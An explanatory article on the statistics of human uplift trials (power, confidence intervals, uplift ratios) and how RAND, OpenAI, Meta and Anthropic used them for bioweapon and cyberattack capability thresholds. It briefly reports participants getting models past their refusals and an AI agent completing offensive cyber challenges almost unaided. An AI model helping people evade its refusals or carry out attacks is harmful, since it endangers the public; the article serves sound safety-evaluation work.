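# The statistical design of human uplift studies and their use in setting AI capability thresholds

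## What a human uplift study measures and how it bears on safeguards

A human uplift study is an experiment that measures how much access to an AI system changes people's performance at a task. Researchers give the system to only one of two comparable groups, assign both the same task and compare the results. The system is usually a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude. Many studies test ordinary work such as programming or customer service. Those relevant to AI safety use a task that stands in for something dangerous, such as planning a biological attack or breaking into a computer network. AI developers draw on the results of these safety studies when they decide how strong a new model's safeguards should be.

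Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, call "uplift" a misnomer because it implies an improvement and some of these studies find none. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 recommendations for designing such experiments, prefers the neutral "treatment effect". The older name is still in use, and an uplift study can report an uplift that is zero or negative.

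### Why developers test people as well as the model

Developers have cheaper ways to examine a model. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a scoring key, which a computer can run without human participants. In red-teaming, testers try to provoke the model into producing something harmful. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) argues that neither method measures uplift, the important quantity. Red-teamers usually stop once the harmful text appears, without checking whether a person could have acted on it or found the same thing with a search engine.

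Benchmarks have a similar gap because they score only the model's answers. A user also has to ask the right questions, notice wrong answers and do the parts of the task that text cannot do for them. A model with excellent scores may therefore add little for someone who cannot tell its good advice from its bad, while a weaker model may help a great deal if it supplies the one thing a user lacked.

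Benchmarks have also become too easy to establish how much risk a model poses. Anthropic (2026), the developer of Claude, said when it announced the third version of its safety policy that its models now pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly. It can no longer use those tests to argue that the risk is low, but it does not think that passing them proves the risk is high. A trial with people addresses the question more directly, but takes time and money. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues pointed out that a trial needs new participants for each new model, whereas a benchmark can simply be run again.

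The case for human uplift studies extends beyond biology. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, from the American research institute RAND, recommends that evaluators make studies of people working with AI a standard part of cybersecurity assessments. Vaccaro and colleagues would also test the model working alone, alongside people alone and people with AI. If the model alone does as well as people using it, those people were probably just passing on its output.

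### From a threat scenario to a safeguard

Several steps separate a trial from a decision about safeguards, and each one involves a judgement that the statistics cannot supply.

An uplift study starts from a threat scenario, which describes who the attacker is, what they already know and what they are trying to do. In the novice scenario, someone with little relevant training uses AI to produce a known kind of weapon that they couldn't have produced otherwise. This is a concern because far more people have a little training than have a lot. In the expert scenario, someone with a PhD or equivalent experience uses AI to produce something worse than existing threats. People in the field disagree about which scenario deserves more attention. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that for risks to humanity's survival, expert uplift matters more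 and will come first. If so, a trial of novices recruits the wrong people.

Running the dangerous activity itself would be unethical, so researchers choose a proxy task, a safer or cheaper one that requires similar abilities. They also need stand-in participants because they can't recruit real attackers. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, show how much researchers must specify at this stage. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) In their study for Amazon, participants in the biology part needed at least one completed college-level course in a relevant life science and could have at most an unfinished degree in the field or similar experience. Participants wrote plans, and specialists graded them without knowing which group had produced them. Grading a plan does not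 test whether the participant could carry it out. Each plan also follows only one of many possible routes, and one expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues warned that finding no uplift on the route studied does not rule out uplift on others.

The developer then compares the trial's estimate with a capability threshold, a level of model ability at which its own policy requires stronger safeguards. Anthropic describes this as an "if-then" commitment. If a model exceeds a certain level, the company introduces stricter protections, such as classifiers that screen questions and answers for dangerous content, limits on who may use the model, and defences against theft of its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has one biological threshold for meaningful help to novices and a higher one that covers helping experts to create new threats.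 The lower threshold requires safeguards before release. At the higher one, OpenAI commits to halting development until it has worked out what safeguards would be adequate. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company was rewriting the framework by August 2026.

Neither biological threshold specifies a number, so somebody must decide how much improvement on a proxy task counts as "meaningful" help. An uplift study is a natural fit only for thresholds that concern help to people, and some thresholds hardly involve human users. For example, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced in September 2026 that the company's Astra model had reached the top cybersecurity level, which depends on what a model can do without a person guiding each step.

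### Two arms and two measures of uplift

The basic design has two groups, called arms. The assisted arm does a task with the AI system, and the control arm does the same task without it, usually with ordinary internet access. Every estimate of uplift is relative to what the control arm had, which may differ from the baseline in the policy. For example, OpenAI's novice threshold is defined relative to the tools available in 2021, while a control arm normally uses the internet as it is at the time of the study.

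Researchers assign participants to the arms at random. If participants could choose, the more able or enthusiastic might pick the AI arm, and researchers could mistake the effect of their ability for the effect of the AI. Random assignment makes the arms alike on average in skill, motivation and every other trait, including those nobody thought to measure. In a well-run trial, any difference in results then comes from the AI system or from chance, and statistical methods can estimate how large a difference chance alone would be likely to produce.

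One comparison in the Amazon study shows why a control group matters. Besides comparing people who planned with and without AI, Gupta and colleagues had one group write a plan unaided on the first day and revise it with AI on the second. People often improve a draft when they return to it, and no group revised its plans without AI, so any improvement on the second day could have come from the model's help, another day's work, or both.

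An endpoint is an outcome that a trial measures, such as the share of participants who finish a laboratory procedure or the average score from graders. Most trials record several, and the primary endpoint is the one researchers choose in advance to decide the result. Choosing in advance matters because each additional endpoint is another chance for a false positive. If an AI system provides no help and a trial has ten independent endpoints, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one is about 40%.

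Two simple formulas turn the endpoint into a measure of uplift. Write *a* for the assisted arm's average score or success rate and *c* for the control arm's. (When the endpoint is success or failure, *c* is the base rate.) Then:

- uplift ratio = *a* / *c*
- uplift difference = *a* − *c*

The ratio and the difference between success rates can rank the same two results in opposite orders. Suppose that on one task 1% of the control arm and 3% of the assisted arm succeed, a ratio of 3 and a difference of 2 percentage points. On another task the rates are 40% and 80%, a ratio of 2 and a difference of 40 points. If 1,000 people attempted each task, AI access would add 20 successes on the first and 400 on the second.

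The difference in success rates is therefore the natural measure for counting additional successful attackers. The argument for the ratio is that a real attack may be far harder than the trial's proxy task, so the trial's success rates will not carry over, but the proportional improvement might. A trial on the proxy task alone cannot confirm that it does. Vaccaro and colleagues choose the ratio as their main measure because it has no units and so allows comparison between tasks with different scoring systems.

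Because nobody can score above 100%, a control arm that scores 20% caps the ratio at 5. Vaccaro and colleagues offer a ratio of 5 as an example of the smallest effect that should cause concern, but no AI system could reach it on a task where the control arm scores above 20%. The ratio is undefined when the control arm has no successes, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as infinite uplift and as a sign that the AI has made an incapable person capable. That reading is risky in a small trial, because an arm of 20 people will record no successes about one time in eight even if the true base rate is 10%.

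### Intervals, power and the two errors

In another invented trial, each arm has 50 people. Ten succeed in the control arm (20%) and fifteen in the assisted arm (30%), an uplift difference of 10 points. A second trial with different volunteers would give a different figure. Researchers express this uncertainty with a confidence interval, a range computed by a method that, over many repeated trials, captures the true value in a stated share of cases, usually 95%. Here the 95% interval runs from about −7 to +27 points for the difference, and from about 0.75 to 3 for the ratio. The data are therefore compatible with an AI system that slightly harms performance and with one that more than doubles the success rate.

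Because the interval includes zero, a conventional report would call this result "no significant difference", meaning that chance alone could plausibly have produced a gap this large. The phrase does not mean that there is no difference, and the best single estimate here is still that AI access raised success by half. With 500 people in each arm and the same success rates, the interval would shrink to roughly 5 to 15 points, and the same 10-point gap would count as significant.

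A trial can produce a false positive, which is a finding of uplift where there is none, or a false negative, which is a failure to detect real uplift. A false positive can lead a developer to impose needless safeguards, which cost money and may turn away legitimate users such as working biologists. A developer reassured by a false negative will release a dangerous model without the safeguards it needs.

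Power is the probability that a trial will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. If AI access raises success from 20% to 30%, a trial with 50 people per arm has about a 21% chance of detecting the effect. Reaching the customary 80% power takes about 290 people per arm. The required size depends heavily on the base rate. At 80% power, detecting a rise from 40% to 80% takes only about 23 people per arm, while detecting a rise from 1% to 3% takes about 770, although that is a larger proportional increase. The sixteen studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees, across all fields, had a median of 110 participants in total. In the novice scenario, where success is rare, a trial of that size is unlikely to detect a tripling of the success rate.

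Researchers disagree about how to balance false positives against false negatives. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that a false negative is worse than a false alarm in this field. They ask for at least 95% power, with the usual 5% chance of a false positive, and for lenient corrections for multiple endpoints, since strict corrections can hide a real risk. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* instead sets the false-positive rate at 0.5% for new causal claims, on the grounds that early errors would set bad precedents in a young field. The stricter rate is sensible for claims about productivity, but in a safety trial of fixed size it shifts risk onto the public, because a trial with 80% power at the 5% rate has only about 50% power at the 0.5% rate.

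*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a report on a pilot study that tried out a laboratory protocol with volunteers, concludes that statistical power and formal hypothesis tests make no sense for uplift studies. It recommends that researchers instead collect detailed measurements at many points along the task and record how people use the AI. This data can explain why an effect does or doesn't appear. It is less useful to a developer deciding whether a model falls above or below a threshold, because that decision requires some estimate of how large the uplift could be.

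Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that researchers with a non-significant result run an equivalence test, which checks whether the effect lies within limits they set beforehand. For a safety decision, the upper limit is what matters. The developer sets a margin, the largest effect it would accept, and checks whether the upper end of the interval falls below it. With a margin of 20 points, the invented trial of 500 people per arm passes because its interval ends at about 15, even though its uplift is statistically significant. The trial of 50 per arm fails despite finding "no significant difference", because its data are compatible with an uplift of 27 points.

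## The first trials, in 2024: RAND, OpenAI and Meta

In January 2024, RAND and OpenAI each published a trial of uplift in planning biological attacks. Meta, the developer of the Llama models, followed in July with a trial of uplift in hacking. None found a statistically significant uplift, but all were small. RAND compared teams, OpenAI compared separate groups of individuals, and Meta compared each volunteer's performance with and without AI.

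### RAND: teams planning an attack

Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, tested whether a language model helped small teams plan a biological attack. The main comparison had 12 teams of three researchers playing the attackers. RAND suggested that each team combine a strategist, someone with biology experience and someone who knew language models well. Each team received one of four scenarios, which set out the attackers' aims, target and resources. Four control teams, one per scenario, had only the internet, while eight assisted teams, two per scenario, also had one of two unnamed models from summer 2023. Every team had seven weeks to write a plan, with a limit of 80 hours of work per member.

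Four specialists in biology and four in security scored the plans for feasibility from 1 to 9, discussed their disagreements at a two-day meeting and then gave final scores. RAND combined the biological and operational scores by taking the square root of their product, because an attack needs both parts to work. Scores of 5 and 1 combine to about 2.2, while two scores of 3 combine to 3.

The assisted teams averaged 3.30 and the control teams 3.52, a difference of −0.22 points with a p-value of 0.64. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the AI made no difference. Mouton and colleagues concluded that the models of the time were not capable of helping to plan such an attack.

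The comparison does not support such a firm conclusion. Calculated from the published team scores, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −1.2 to +0.8 points, so the data are compatible with an AI system that raises plan scores by nearly a quarter. Mouton and colleagues wrote that their sample could have detected a change of about 1.0 point. However, that is the smallest observed difference that would be statistically significant. If the true effect were that size, about half of all repeat trials would miss significance, so the power would be about 50%. The customary 80% requires a true effect of about 1.4 points. Mouton and colleagues also suggested that a sample ten times larger could detect a difference of 0.22 points. By the same arithmetic, a trial would need about 400 teams to have 80% power for an effect that small.

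When teams are the units, each data point takes more of the participants' time. Each three-person team wrote one plan and received one score, so the sample size was 12 rather than 36, even though the teams could spend up to a combined 2,880 hours on their plans. But the task was more realistic than a short test, because the teams had time to read, argue and divide the work.

Differences between teams were also much larger than any effect of the AI. RAND ran three extra assisted teams on one of the scenarios. Two had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models, and their plans ranked last and third from last among all 15. The third was skilled at getting models past their refusals and earned the highest score, but its members relied mainly on careful reading of the academic literature, and the model contributed little. Its plan was also scored without the discussion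 meeting, which lowered the other teams' scores by more than half a point on average. With only four control teams, one unusually strong or weak team can create an apparent effect or hide a real one.

The result is also harder to interpret because one of the two models refused to answer many detailed questions, and its users went back to Google. The trial therefore measured the models together with their safeguards, and a model without refusals might have helped more. It is more reassuring that no team, with or without AI, produced a plan that the graders considered satisfactory.

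### OpenAI: 100 people working alone

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial of GPT-4 with individuals instead of teams. OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with PhDs and professional laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university course in biology. Within each group, it randomly assigned 25 people to use GPT-4 and the internet and 25 to use the internet alone. In this parallel-group design, each person works under only one condition, so nothing they learn with the AI can affect their performance without it.

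Participants wrote answers to five tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat. The tasks came in random order, and each concerned a different biological agent so that nobody would learn the whole process for any one weapon. The supervised sessions lasted up to five hours, but the median participant finished in about three, and only two ran out of time. Participants therefore worked roughly 300 hours in total, about a tenth of what RAND allowed its 12 teams.

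Graders from the biosecurity firm Gryphon Scientific scored the answers without knowing who had used GPT-4. They gave marks out of 10 for accuracy (whether the answer included the key steps), completeness (whether it included the details needed to carry them out) and innovation. OpenAI also recorded how long each task took and how hard participants found it.

Experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher on accuracy and 0.82 points higher on completeness than experts without it. For students, the differences were 0.25 and 0.41 points. OpenAI found no time savings, and innovation scores were low in every arm. OpenAI acknowledged that the completeness gains may partly reflect a difference in style, because language models write long answers and people don't always write down every detail they find.

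The experts and students used different versions of GPT-4, so their results don't show that the model helped experts more. The experts had a helpful-only model, while the students had the public version and spent some of their time trying to get around its refusals. The students were also more experienced than OpenAI had intended, with a median age of 25.

After a correction for multiple comparisons, none of the differences was statistically significant. OpenAI summarised the result as "at most a mild uplift".

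### What 25 people per arm can detect

For average scores, researchers usually express an effect in standard deviations, a measure of how widely individual scores spread around their average. With *n* people in each arm, the smallest effect that a trial can reliably detect is approximately:

detectable effect = (*z*₁ + *z*₂) × √(2/*n*)

Here *z*₁ depends on the false-positive rate and *z*₂ on the power. For a two-sided test at the 5% level, which can detect a difference in either direction, *z*₁ is 1.96, and for 80% power, *z*₂ is 0.84. With 25 people per arm, the detectable effect is 2.80 × 0.283, or about 0.79 standard deviations. An effect of that size would lift the average assisted participant above about 79% of the control arm. The trial would often miss a smaller effect.

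Testing many endpoints produces extra false positives. The Bonferroni correction limits them by dividing the 5% significance level by the number of tests. With ten tests, each has to reach the 0.5% level, which keeps the chance of any false positive at 5% or less. But the stricter level raises *z*₁ to 2.81 and the detectable effect to about 1.03 standard deviations.

OpenAI did not state how many comparisons it corrected for. It tested all five measures on all five tasks in both groups, which makes 50 comparisons if it counted them all. The table shows how much harder each correction makes it to detect an effect in a trial with 25 people per arm.

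| Number of tests | Level for each test | Detectable effect at 80% power (standard deviations) | Power to detect 0.79 standard deviations | People per arm needed to restore 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.79 | 80% | 25 |
| 10 | 0.5% | 1.03 | 50% | 43 |
| 50 | 0.1% | 1.17 | 31% | 55 |

OpenAI tested only for improvement, using one-sided tests, which are slightly more sensitive than two-sided tests. The detectable effect is 0.70 standard deviations for one test and 0.97 for ten.

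### The dispute over OpenAI's correction

OpenAI said in a footnote that the difference would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy and made no correction. It did not say whether this applied to the experts, the students or both groups combined.

The psychologist Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, argued that OpenAI should have reported this test. He said the Bonferroni correction is meant for studies in which a scientist tries many unrelated comparisons and reports whichever one succeeds, whereas OpenAI's trial had one obvious question, whether GPT-4 makes people more accurate, that a single test could answer. He argued that OpenAI had probably inadvertently made a real result look like a null one by adding a needless correction.

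He also pointed out that on all five tasks, more experts scored at least 8 out of 10 for accuracy with GPT-4 than without it. On one task, four of the 25 experts with GPT-4 scored that high, compared with one of the 25 in the control arm. He likened the pattern across the five tasks to five coin tosses all landing heads, which happens one time in 32.

These patterns are weaker evidence than Marcus suggests. The same 50 experts did all five tasks, so the results are not independent, and a few unusually able people in the assisted arm could have put that arm ahead on every task. On the single task, even if GPT-4 made no difference, at least four of five successes would fall in the assisted arm about one time in six.

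The stronger argument for correcting for multiple comparisons is that OpenAI reported five measures without naming a primary endpoint. Total accuracy looks like the obvious choice in hindsight, but a critic could have made a similar case for completeness or the number of high scores if either had been significant instead. Marcus called for a larger follow-up trial of experts with a single preregistered test, which would remove this problem because the researchers would publicly commit to the test before collecting data.

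The Bonferroni correction was still a poor fit for this trial because it is stricter than necessary when endpoints are correlated, as accuracy and completeness scores for the same answer probably are. Ten perfectly correlated endpoints would amount to a single test, and the correction would cut its false-positive rate from the intended 5% to 0.5%.

The correction also conflicts with the purpose of the trial. OpenAI wanted a "tripwire" that would warn of dangerous capabilities, and wrote that false negatives could be much worse than false positives in such evaluations. With the correction for ten tests, a trial of this size would miss an effect of 0.79 standard deviations half the time instead of one time in five. The uncorrected test of total accuracy is therefore more sensible for a tripwire, provided the developer treats a positive result as a reason to investigate further and not as proof.

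Neither test, though, can support the claim that the uplift was "at most" mild, because that claim depends on the upper end of the confidence interval. If OpenAI's footnote refers to the experts, their gain in accuracy only just reached significance, which implies that its 95% interval could extend to about 1.9 points, more than twice the estimate. OpenAI had no margin to compare this with, and it acknowledged that nobody yet knew how large an increase would be dangerous.

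Walsh (2024), by contrast, argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that even "mild uplift in biological threat creation" might overstate the result, because the participants only had to find information, not create anything.

### Meta: each volunteer as their own control

Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2024), in *CYBERSECEVAL 3*, tested whether Meta's largest Llama 3 model helped people to break into computers. The volunteers were 62 Meta employees, 31 with experience in offensive security and 31 with technical backgrounds but no such experience. Each spent an hour attacking a practice computer with only a search engine. After a break of five to ten minutes, they spent another hour attacking a different computer with both a search engine and a helpful-only version of the model. The endpoints were how many of four phases each volunteer completed, from scanning the network to taking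 full control, and how long each phase took. Volunteers timed themselves, and the study lead checked their reports against records of the commands they typed.

This is a within-person design. Its advantage is that stable differences in skill between people largely drop out, because each volunteer's second hour is compared with their own first hour. How much this helps depends on *r*, the correlation between a person's two scores. With *n* people in total, 80% power and a two-sided 5% test:

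detectable effect = 2.80 × √(2(1 − *r*)/*n*)

If *r* is 0.5, a within-person trial needs about 32 people to detect an effect of half a standard deviation, while a parallel-group trial needs 126 people, 63 per arm. By this calculation, Meta's trial with 31 novices could have detected a smaller effect than OpenAI's trial with 50 experts.

The weakness of Meta's version is that everyone worked without the model first. Anything else that changed between the two hours therefore became part of the estimate:

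measured difference = uplift + order effect

Some of these changes would make the model look better than it was, since volunteers could apply in the second hour what they had learned in the first. Others would make it look worse. The second hour sometimes overlapped with volunteers' meetings, and one volunteer hesitated to interrupt the model's long answers in case the researchers wanted the complete output.

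The novices completed 39 phases with the model and 32 without it, an increase of 22%, while the experts completed 6% fewer with it. Neither change was statistically significant (p = 0.34 and p = 0.75). Learning alone could explain the difference between the groups, because an hour's practice probably teaches a novice more than it teaches an expert. Alternatively, the model might have helped novices and slowed experts down. Wan and colleagues acknowledged that they could not separate these explanations and that the trial could detect only large effects, yet they described the uplift as "negligible".

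Meta did randomise which computer came first, so a difference in difficulty between the two would not distort the comparison. It could also have randomised the order of the conditions, which is called a crossover design. A practice effect of the same size in both orders would then cancel out, since half the volunteers would benefit from it with the model and half without. But volunteers who used the model first might remember what it had taught them, which would improve their performance without it and make the uplift look smaller. Meta's fixed order avoids that problem. Adding a group that works for both hours without the model would measure the order effect directly, but would require more volunteers.

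The analysis probably also lost some of the design's precision. Meta used a log-rank test, which compares how quickly two groups reach some event, such as completing a phase. The standard form of this test assumes that different people worked the two hours, so it gains little precision from measuring each person twice.

Of the 31 novices, 22 felt they had learned faster or more efficiently with the model, but across the trial, people's opinions of the model had almost no correlation with how much time they saved using it. No novice took full control of a computer in either hour, so the trial could not have distinguished a useless model from a slightly helpful one on that outcome, which was the closest to a real attack.

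### Later trials

Later researchers addressed several of these weaknesses. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) preregistered its analysis and had novices do laboratory work in up to 39 four-hour sessions. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) gave novices several models at once, so its result did not depend on a single model. In cybersecurity, two trials from 2026 had very different results.

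RAND ran the larger study for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted three simulated multi-step attacks. Half had access to AI models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. On the easiest attack, AI access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among participants with more technical experience. Most of the estimated effects on completing an attack were not statistically significant, and almost nobody finished the harder attacks with or without AI.

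Those results don't rule out a substantial effect. If the trial had compared all 157 people at once and a fifth of the control arm had succeeded, it would have had 80% power only for an increase of about 20 percentage points, and the novices were only part of that sample. The novices' gains were largest on the first questions of each attack, which RAND interpreted as help with getting started. Novices who finished a challenge also did so 2.2 times faster with AI, but that comparison includes only the people who finished, so random assignment no longer guarantees that it is fair.

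The finding was out of date before RAND published it in May 2026. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an AI agent that can run commands on a computer on its own. Using models available in April 2026, it solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The human participants had eight hours and mostly chat-based help. The person supervising the agent supplied no meaningful security knowledge and intervened only when a process got stuck. The follow-up had no human control arm, but where almost no one succeeds unaided, an agent that succeeds nearly alone implies a very large uplift for anyone able to install it.

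In the second trial, *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied the use of an agent of this kind in penetration testing, in which security workers attack a network with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. They matched 40 participants into 20 pairs, mainly by experience, and randomly chose which member of each pair could use Claude Code running a DeepSeek model. Matching recovers some of the precision of a within-person design, and it avoids learning effects because each person does the task only once.

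After eight hours, the assisted arm averaged 65.95 points and the control arm 26.75, an uplift ratio of about 2.5. More serious weaknesses earned more points. The assisted member scored higher in 18 of the 20 pairs. If assistance made no difference, a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would occur only about once in 2,500 trials. The result stayed significant after a Holm correction, which is less strict than Bonferroni because it applies the strictest level only to the smallest p-value and relaxes it for each one after that. A small trial can therefore produce a clear result when the effect is large and the participants are well matched.

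Several factors could explain why the two trials' results differed. The agent in the second trial could carry out steps itself, while most of RAND's participants had to act on a chatbot's advice. The second trial also scored partial success, so it could detect improvements that fell short of a complete attack. Its participants had penetration testing experience and may have been better at directing the AI than RAND's novices.

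Yu and colleagues also ran the agent alone, a comparison that Vaccaro and colleagues recommend. It scored 76, higher than the average for people using it, so much of the measured uplift may have come from participants letting the agent work. But it did not get from the outer part of the network into the internal systems, which 13 of the 20 assisted participants and 3 of the 20 in the control arm reached. Yu and colleagues took this as a sign that people and AI together can do what neither can easily do alone. One run is weak evidence for that, because an agent that reached the internal systems in half of its runs could easily fail in the only one observed.

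## Anthropic's 2025 planning trial and the safeguards for Claude Opus 4

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4, and gave stronger safeguards to Opus 4 only. A small human uplift study contributed to that decision. Unlike the trials of 2024, it found a large uplift, which Anthropic could compare with numerical limits it had already set. Such trials were rare. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), which compares seven AI companies, lists one from Anthropic and none from the other six.

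### Design and results

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), which reports the company's tests of Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, describes a trial in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources. A second group also had Opus 4, and a third also had Sonnet 4, both with their safeguards removed. Anthropic hired the participants through two outside firms, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric covering the key steps. Anthropic did not report whether it assigned people to the groups at random, or whether the graders knew which group each plan came from.

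| Arm | Average score | Uplift ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 25% ± 13% | |
| Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
| Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |

All the participants' plans contained critical failures, meaning errors that would each make a plan fail. The scores therefore measure how much of a plan people got right, not how often they produced one that would work.

Anthropic judged that an uplift ratio of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable and that a ratio of 5 or more would create significant additional risk. It attributed both limits to its own threat analysis and did not publish the derivation. It had used the same limits earlier in 2025 for the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. At that time, it explained that it had based them on a hypothetical "real-world" trial, in which people would also need materials, equipment and practical skill. It applied them to written plans as well, which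 it considered conservative.

### What Anthropic decided, and on what evidence

Anthropic's policy sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Earlier models had the ASL-2 protections, which include training a model to refuse dangerous requests. ASL-3 adds classifiers that block dangerous biological content in real time and stronger defences against theft of the model's weights. A model reaches the ASL-3 threshold for weapons if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain or use them. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that ASL-3 also applies when the company has not yet determined that a model is sufficiently far below the threshold. To keep a model at ASL-2, Anthropic therefore needed to make that determination, called a rule-out.

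Anthropic decided that Sonnet 4 did not meet the ASL-3 threshold. Opus 4's ratio of 2.53 was also below 2.8, so a rule based on the estimate alone would have cleared it. Anthropic instead judged the result "sufficiently close" that it could not rule out the capability, but did not specify what margin would have let it do so. It released Opus 4 under ASL-3 as a precaution and said it had not determined whether the model had crossed the threshold.

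The trial was part of the evidence. Deloitte's specialists also questioned the models for three days and reported that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in some parts of the process, although both models made errors that would have stopped many attackers. Some outside testers found Opus 4 different in kind from any other model they had tested.

Anthropic also had the models work alone on two long virology tasks. It had decided that a score below 50% would rule out the capability, a score above 80% would count as evidence for it, and a score in between would require further evaluation. Opus 4 scored 83% and 72%, passing the upper threshold on one task. Sonnet 4 scored 55% and 63.5%, which is between the two thresholds on both.

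Other tests were less useful or gave contrary evidence. Even Sonnet 3.7 had beaten the human expert average on a set of questions about virology laboratory work, so that test could no longer rule anything out. On 33 questions about biological weapons, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 each beat the experts on 17, one fewer than Sonnet 3.7 and well short of Anthropic's threshold of 27.

According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company decided after launching Sonnet 3.7 to put the stronger protections on its next most advanced model, even if it had not established that they were necessary. It wanted them ready before they were required, and expected to need practice in running them. Anthropic therefore needed the trial to determine whether it could safely do without the safeguards, rather than to justify building them.

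### How uncertain was the ratio of 2.53?

That answer depends on the uncertainty in the ratio, which Anthropic did not report. It gave a ± figure for each average, but neither the text nor the figure's caption defines it, and Anthropic left this part of the card unchanged in a later revision. The sign has three common meanings:

- The standard error, which estimates how far an average is likely to be from the true value because of chance in who took part.
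- The half-width of a 95% confidence interval, which is about 1.96 standard errors.
- The standard deviation of the individual scores. Dividing it by the square root of the number of people gives the standard error.

An approximate interval for the ratio is possible under each. Errors in a ratio are lopsided, because a control average that is 10 points too low distorts the ratio more than one that is 10 points too high. Statisticians usually deal with this by taking the logarithm, which turns the ratio into a difference, and converting back at the end. If *a* and *c* are the average scores of the assisted and control arms, and *s*ₐ and *s*꜀ are their standard errors, then:

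*k* = exp(1.96 × √((*s*ₐ/*a*)² + (*s*꜀/*c*)²))

95% interval for the ratio = (*a*/*c*) ÷ *k* to (*a*/*c*) × *k*

For Opus 4, if 13 points is the standard error, the square root is √(0.206² + 0.52²), or about 0.56, and *k* is about 3.0. Dividing and multiplying 2.53 by *k* gives an interval from 0.84 to 7.6. The table repeats the calculation for the other possible meanings of the figure and for Sonnet 4, assuming nine people per arm where the calculation depends on sample size.

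| Meaning of ± | Standard error of the control average | Interval for Opus 4 (ratio 2.53) | Interval for Sonnet 4 (ratio 1.70) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard error | 13 points | 0.84 to 7.6 | 0.54 to 5.3 |
| Half-width of a 95% interval | 6.6 points | 1.45 to 4.4 | 0.95 to 3.0 |
| Standard deviation | 4.3 points | 1.8 to 3.6 | 1.2 to 2.5 |

These intervals are slightly too narrow for such small groups. A standard correction widens those in the bottom row to about 1.7 to 3.8 for Opus 4 and 1.1 to 2.6 for Sonnet 4.

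Standard error is the least plausible meaning of the ± figures. With nine people, a standard error of 13 points implies a standard deviation of 39. For a control arm that averaged 25%, that would require something like two people scoring above 90% with only the internet and everyone else scoring close to zero. The Sonnet 3.7 results include a figure of ±21 points, which is too large to be the standard error of percentage scores from eight or more people, though Anthropic did not report the size of those groups.

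Choosing between the other two is harder. Elsewhere in the Opus 4 card, Anthropic reports that a model responded harmlessly to 98.43% of test prompts, ± 0.30%. A yes-or-no outcome with that average has a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points, so the ± figure there must describe the precision of the average. This slightly favours the half-width, but different staff may have prepared the biology results and used the sign differently.

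The uplift difference is 38 points, with a 95% interval of about 20 to 56 points if the ± figures are half-widths and 26 to 50 if they are standard deviations. Opus 4 clearly helped under either plausible reading. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) fairly contrasts this result with an earlier planning trial of similar design that found no significant difference.

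The trial shows much less clearly whether the uplift was acceptable by Anthropic's own standard. All three intervals for Opus 4 contain the limit of 2.8, so the trial could not show that the true ratio was below it. Anthropic's refusal to clear the model was therefore statistically sound, though it published no such calculation. For Sonnet 4, the answer depends on what the ± figures mean, which is not defined. If they are standard deviations, the interval ends below 2.8 and the trial supports a rule-out. If they are half-widths, the interval extends to 3.0 and the trial does not support one.

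Sonnet 4's ratio of 1.70 may also be too low, because participants used an earlier version of the model that Anthropic thought was probably less capable than the one it released. The company planned more analysis but didn't expect it to change the decision.

The comparison between the two models is more reliable than the comparison of either model with the limit, because both ratios use the same control average, which cancels out when one is divided by the other. Participants with Opus 4 scored 1.5 times as high as those with Sonnet 4, regardless of how the control group scored.

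### How far the ratio depends on the control arm

The control arm contributes about 86% of the statistical uncertainty in Opus 4's ratio, because an error of 13 points is a much larger fraction of 25 than of 63. If the ± figures are standard deviations, tripling the assisted arm to 27 people would leave the interval almost unchanged, at 1.8 to 3.6. Tripling the control arm instead would narrow it to about 2.0 to 3.2. Anthropic would have needed about 120 people in each arm to bring the upper end down to 2.8 with the same ratio.

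A small change in the control score can alter the verdict. The next table varies the control score while the assisted scores stay at 63% and 42%.

| Control score | Opus 4 ratio | Sonnet 4 ratio | Highest possible ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 4.2 | 2.8 | 6.7 |
| 20% | 3.2 | 2.1 | 5.0 |
| 22.5% | 2.8 | 1.9 | 4.4 |
| 25% | 2.5 | 1.7 | 4.0 |
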